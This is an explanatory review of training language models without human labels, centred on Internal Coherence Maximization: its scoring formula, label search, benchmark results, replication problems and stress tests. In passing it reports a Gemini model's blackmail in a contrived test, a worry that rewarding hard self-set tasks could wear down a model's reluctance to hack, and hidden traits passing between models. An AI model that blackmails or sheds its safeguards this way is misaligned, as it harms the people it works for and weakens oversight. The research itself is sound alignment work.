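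When a system writes its own tasks, rewarding it for difficult ones could also weaken its safeguards. The system in *Absolute Zero* learns to set programming problems that are hard but solvable. A commenter worries that some problems might be hard because the model objects to them, for instance because they involve hacking, and that training would then teach it to overcome its reluctance. This worry is speculative, but the commenter connects it with an established finding that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also became more likely to advocate murder or drug abuse.

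### Choosing the text

When developers choose the corpus for a corpus-based reward, they decide which thoughts will score well. The reward favours working out what would frighten the reader into paying if the corpus is fraudulent emails, and working out what a patient needs to know if it is good medical advice. The formula is the same in both cases, so the choice of text is a human judgement about what to reward, even though nobody labels the model's outputs.

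Choosing a collection of documents is a coarse judgement, however. Picking one of 1,000 collections conveys at most 10 bits of information about what the developer wants. Accepting or rejecting a million documents one at a time could convey up to a million bits, but the developer would then be labelling data again. Each decision also covers a whole document, including its mistakes. Even excluding every cruel text would not determine how a model acts on what it knows, because a responsible guide to preventing fraud also explains how fraud works.

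Removing unwanted examples can fail even when developers know what they want to remove. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied this in supervised fine-tuning at Google DeepMind, looking at three traits of a Gemini model: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. They traced much of the date confusion and blackmail to the "teacher" model that wrote the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, using a different teacher's answers removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts did not. Presumably the rest of the data was enough to teach the old behaviour, and the new answers taught something that replaced it. If the same holds for other kinds of training, adding good text may work better than removing bad text.

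Some traits may pass from one language model to another through unrelated text, an effect called subliminal learning. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a trait through three lines of language models for ten generations. The trait appeared in 100 of 180 responses in the first generation and 38 in the tenth, compared with none of the original model's 300 responses. A measurement of the models' internal activity declined less than the trait's expression in responses, so testing behaviour alone would have overstated how far the trait had faded.

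These two studies provide only indirect evidence about corpus-based rewards. They involve fine-tuning on text from other models, and Engels and Nanda describe subliminal learning as an effect between models that start from the same weights. A mixed collection of human writing might have no such effect. RLP also extracts far less information from a text than fine-tuning does, so it is less able to pass on hidden traits. Still, the findings are a reason to test a model's behaviour after training instead of inferring it from a list of approved documents.

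Developers can use what a model has learned about people more directly by asking it questions. A commenter in *Absolute Zero* describes AI feedback as a program that has the model predict behaviour reflecting human preferences, then turns the predictions into a training signal. The reward then depends on what people would approve of rather than on what an author happened to write next. Someone still has to choose the question, and "Which answer would most people pick?" and "Which answer would this person be glad of in a year?" can have different answers. The commenter thinks we do not yet know how to combine such viewpoints, or where human feedback remains necessary.

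## Replacing human labels with labels a model finds coherent

Asking a model what people would approve of draws on what it already knows, but someone still has to check its answers, and on hard questions that may be impossible. A person who cannot follow either of two proofs cannot say which is better, and RLHF has taught small models to persuade judges who had too little time to check their work. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), many of whom work at Anthropic, use no human labels in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), keeps whichever set of the model's own answers fits together best.

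ICM starts with a pretrained model and unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". It labels each claim true or false, and developers then fine-tune the model on those labels.

### Scoring a set of labels

Mutual predictability measures how probable the model finds each label when it has all the other claims and their labels in its context:

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims)

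Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label and D is the whole labelled set. If the labels all follow one idea that the model recognises, such as mathematical correctness, it can infer each label from the rest. Unfortunately, it can also do this if every label is "true". The score therefore subtracts I(D), a count of labels that contradict each other under a simple rule, for example that A and B cannot each be better than the other:

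U(D) = α P(D) − I(D)

The weight α is usually 50. Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (cheating the small programs that check code) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 need opposite labels, and so do claims 3 and 4. The probabilities in this table are invented, and for simplicity each set has the same probability for all four labels:

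| Labels of claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | Contradictory pairs | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.50 | 0 | −138.6 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | 2 | −14.3 |

The correct labels in the top row have the best score of the three sets without contradictions. Calling everything true scores even higher, because its two contradictions subtract only 4 points (the formula counts each pair in both orders), while α multiplies every difference in predictability by 50. Wen and colleagues also found that maximising the score left many contradictions, so their search fixes them as it runs.

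### The search

Two thousand claims have 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, so the program builds up one set gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, strongly favouring claims that could contradict one it has already labelled.
3. It gives this claim the label that the model finds most probable in light of the existing labels.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, it compares the consistent ways of labelling both claims and keeps the one with the highest score.
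5. It accepts the change if U(D) has risen. If U(D) has changed by a negative amount Δ, it accepts with probability e^(Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and slowly falls.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat, and the program can return to claims it has already labelled.

Step 4 lets the search undo early mistakes. Suppose one of the random labels marks 5 + 5 = 8 as true. When the contradictory claim 5 + 5 = 10 comes up, the program can flip the old label instead of rejecting the new one.

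The search occasionally accepts a lower score, which helps it escape from a poor set of labels, though not always. The program relabels one pair at a time, so to get from the second row of the table to the first, it has to pass through a mixed set like the third row. That lowers the score by 67 points, and even with T at 10 the chance of accepting such a fall is about 0.1%. A few bad labels seem to do less harm in a larger collection. When Wen and colleagues deliberately started with only wrong labels, final accuracy dropped moderately.

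The label search produces a dataset without changing the model's weights, so it is not reinforcement learning. Developers use the dataset for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They use reinforcement learning only if they fit a reward model to the labels and train an assistant on its scores.

### Coherent labels and short codes

Labels that predict one another take few bits to store together. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) state this precisely for a score closely related to ICM's. They define coherence as the sum of each label's log-probability given only the labels before it. The negative of this sum is the code length of the labels.

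ICM also conditions each label on the ones after it, which a decoder could not do. This matters when all the labels depend on one choice. Suppose 100 labels all follow from a single yes-or-no question, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 90%. Encoding the labels in order takes 0.15 bits if the answer is yes and 3.32 bits if it is no, a difference of only about 3 bits however many labels there are. ICM gives both sets a perfect score of zero, because any 99 labels determine the remaining one. A completely wrong labelling can therefore score as well as the right one.

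As with confidence rewards, the model produces the text whose probability it measures. Qiu and colleagues therefore attribute the supervision to what the model learned during pretraining. They prove that, among penalties based on description length, one that uses the best available approximation to the source of the true answers maximises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. In practice, that approximation is a pretrained model. They add that a good lower bound does not show that coherence beats other methods on typical problems.

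Qiu and colleagues also found over-optimisation. They used a related search to make a small Llama model's answers to school maths problems more coherent, which raised accuracy from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires the correct answers. Some preliminary runs collapsed onto a narrow set of answers, so they drew half of the later samples from the model's original context.

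### Results where the answers are known

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three tasks: judging solutions to GSM8K's school maths problems, spotting common misconceptions in TruthfulQA, and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses in a dataset called Alpaca. They fine-tuned Llama models with 8 billion weights for the maths and 70 billion for the rest. These are accuracies in percent on new examples:

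| Task | No training | Dataset's own labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |

ICM scored within about a point of the correct labels on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. On Alpaca it beat human labels, but each of those labels came from one annotator, while the test used the majority view of four. The Alpaca result is therefore better evidence that ICM can beat noisy human labels than that it can beat careful human judgement.

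A fourth task comes closer to the problem that motivates the method, because the model can do it better than people can. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to say which one the man wrote. Five people hired for the study were right 60% of the time. Llama was right about 80% of the time with ICM's labels, the same as with the correct labels, but did much worse with the people's labels.

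### Training an assistant

Wen and colleagues then tried ICM on Anthropic's production data. They used Claude 4 Sonnet's pretrained model to label 5,000 comparisons by which response was more helpful, harmless and honest, and trained a reward model on the labels. They trained one assistant against this reward model for 250,000 episodes, and another against a reward model based on production-grade human labels. The two assistants had similar average scores under Claude 4 Opus's reward model. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

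The first version of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, from June 2025, reported that an unsupervised assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart in 60% of comparisons. Both were far behind Anthropic's released Haiku model, which was trained for much longer on much more data and beat the same counterpart 92% of the time. The revised version used a stronger model and reported a tie between the unsupervised and human-supervised assistants, which supersedes the earlier result.

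The revised paper's reward-model tests also suggest that ICM's advantage over human labels does not simply grow as models get stronger. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM's labels were slightly better than thousands of human ones. With Claude 4 Sonnet, human labels were better on average, especially on hard chat and maths comparisons. Wen and colleagues expect ICM to outperform human labels when models are broadly superhuman, but so far the stronger model has gained more from good human labels. ICM's advantage is clearest where such labels are scarce. With Sonnet, 5,000 ICM labels beat 512 human ones by 6%.

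The judge in this test, Claude 4 Opus's reward model, presumably learned largely from human preferences, so it could not give an assistant a higher score for being right where people are wrong.

The production test also used a different algorithm, because long conversations do not fit into one context. The program splits the data into parts. For each part, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on the labels of the other parts and uses that copy to relabel the part left out. It resolves conflicts between labels in favour of the most confident one. This version never calculates U(D) or rejects a change, so the assistant is evidence for repeated self-labelling with a consistency rule, but provides little evidence about the original search.

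### Whether the search is necessary

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that much simpler methods do nearly as well. Putting a few examples with random labels into the prompt closed 53–93% of the gap between no examples and many correctly labelled ones. Even with random labels, the examples show the model what the task is and how to respond. Feeding the model's predictions back as examples for the next round, and removing contradictions, closed 83–100% of the gap. With fine-tuning, this method closed 91–99% of the corresponding gap.

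When the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by around ten points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly stayed the same or fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that training on large amounts of correct data adds new knowledge to the model, whereas training on its own labels only brings out knowledge it already has. They did not test ICM with 30,000 examples.

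They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled all 256 examples. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were right, and other researchers reported similar problems. Without correct labels to check against, nobody would know to stop at 75%. The search is also slow because it rescores every existing label at each step. For 256 examples, that means at least 33,000 runs of the model, which took hours on four high-end chips.

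The TruthfulQA result has a more basic problem. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule in that test used the true labels, because it required answers to the same question to share a label if their true labels matched. For example, four answers to one question name London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as Europe's biggest city that is not a seat of government. All four have the same true label, so if the model recognises one as false, the rule marks the other three false as well. ICM's 90.9% therefore relied on some information from the true labels.

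Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability with most of ICM's success. A researcher who mentored follow-up work doubts this in a forum discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. The simpler methods can't show which view is right, because they also choose labels that the existing labels make likely. A better test would hold the labels' accuracy fixed and vary how well they predict one another.

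Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to guess how most people in a country or political party would answer some opinion survey questions. They then put those guesses in a model's prompt and tested the model on other questions. When they made the guesses less coherent but kept the same number correct, accuracy on the new questions fell by roughly eight points. Coherent labels therefore seem to help, even if finding them doesn't require ICM's compute-heavy search.

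### Opinions and moral judgements

Mahbub and colleagues' results suggest that some models can supply the values that developers would otherwise collect from people. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the answers ICM generated worked as well as real survey answers, scoring 71.7% versus 71.2% for countries and 81.9% versus 81.0% for American political groups. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples on three of four datasets, so the method needs a model that has already learned enough about the groups.

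*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral questions. On a sample of everyday judgements, ICM's labels agreed with people's at least 81% of the time for all four models tested. With the smaller Llama model, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on common-sense morality but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons, which involve choosing the more pleasant of two events.

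ICM also reportedly reduced errors on a test of social bias to 4.1%, from 12.0% for the pretrained models and 9.9% for chat models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test checks whether a model affirms human rights for 213 groups of people. Calling every statement true would produce no errors, and mutual predictability favours that kind of uniform labelling.

These experiments show that models can predict many human judgements without new labels, but not that they will act on them.

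### Preferences the model has no reason to guess

ICM can only find a concept that is already salient to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with an imaginary person who likes any poem that mentions the sun. They asked the model to judge which of two poems was better and counted the sun poem as correct. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the question or in the model's concept of a good poem indicated this preference, and making the labels more coherent could not reveal it.

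In their summary, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen and colleagues write that ICM offers limited control over a model's behaviour and that people still need to write a task description or a set of principles. They suggest using ICM to label which response follows a principle better, while people check that the model has understood the principle as intended.

With the sun poems, a person can at least see that the model picks the wrong ones. A worse case is when questions have two coherent sets of answers, one true and one that people want to hear. If a model can infer the popular answer to each of 1,000 questions with 99% confidence and the true answer with 98%, then with α at 50 the popular set scores about 500 points higher. The researcher in the forum discussion says his enthusiasm for ICM depends on how it handles such cases.

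### Stress tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets to provoke such failures. They tested several methods that look for truth in a model's internal activity, and one that feeds predictions back into the prompt. They used the latter instead of ICM, which takes more compute.

For maths problems, the researchers added a remark that a professor favoured one of the two answers, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten points. Extra punctuation in one answer lowered accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two. The professor's opinion was apparently a more salient basis for labelling than punctuation or tense. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods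 produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

The methods also struggled to detect rare dangers. They had to rank malicious sequences of computer commands as more suspicious than safe ones, after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe. No unsupervised method scored above 0.75, where guessing scores 0.5. A detector trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers, such as which of two is larger, scored 0.87 with the larger Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. So training on a few labels from an easy task can work better than training without labels on the target task, but not reliably.

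The methods were also about as confident on political questions with no correct answer as they were on mathematics. In their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues add that repeated self-labelling ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct, which is a coherent set of labels. Combining several methods, or adding labels from easier tasks, helped in some tests but not in others. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, because people would use these methods where they have no answers to check against.

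A small number of human labels can correct some errors. For each of the three countries where ICM did worst, Mahbub and colleagues collected four real survey answers to the questions where ICM was least confident, then ran the search again. Accuracy for Nigeria reached 70%, compared with 42% when they chose the four questions at random. They used a single random seed, so the size of the difference is uncertain. They attribute the weak results to a lack of text about some populations, but that explanation does not fit Britain well, and Britain was one of the three countries.

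Asking people to check only the labels a model is least confident about also leaves the rest unchecked. If a model labels a thousand claims by political leaning and each label strongly supports the others, the model will be confident about most of them, and people will check few.
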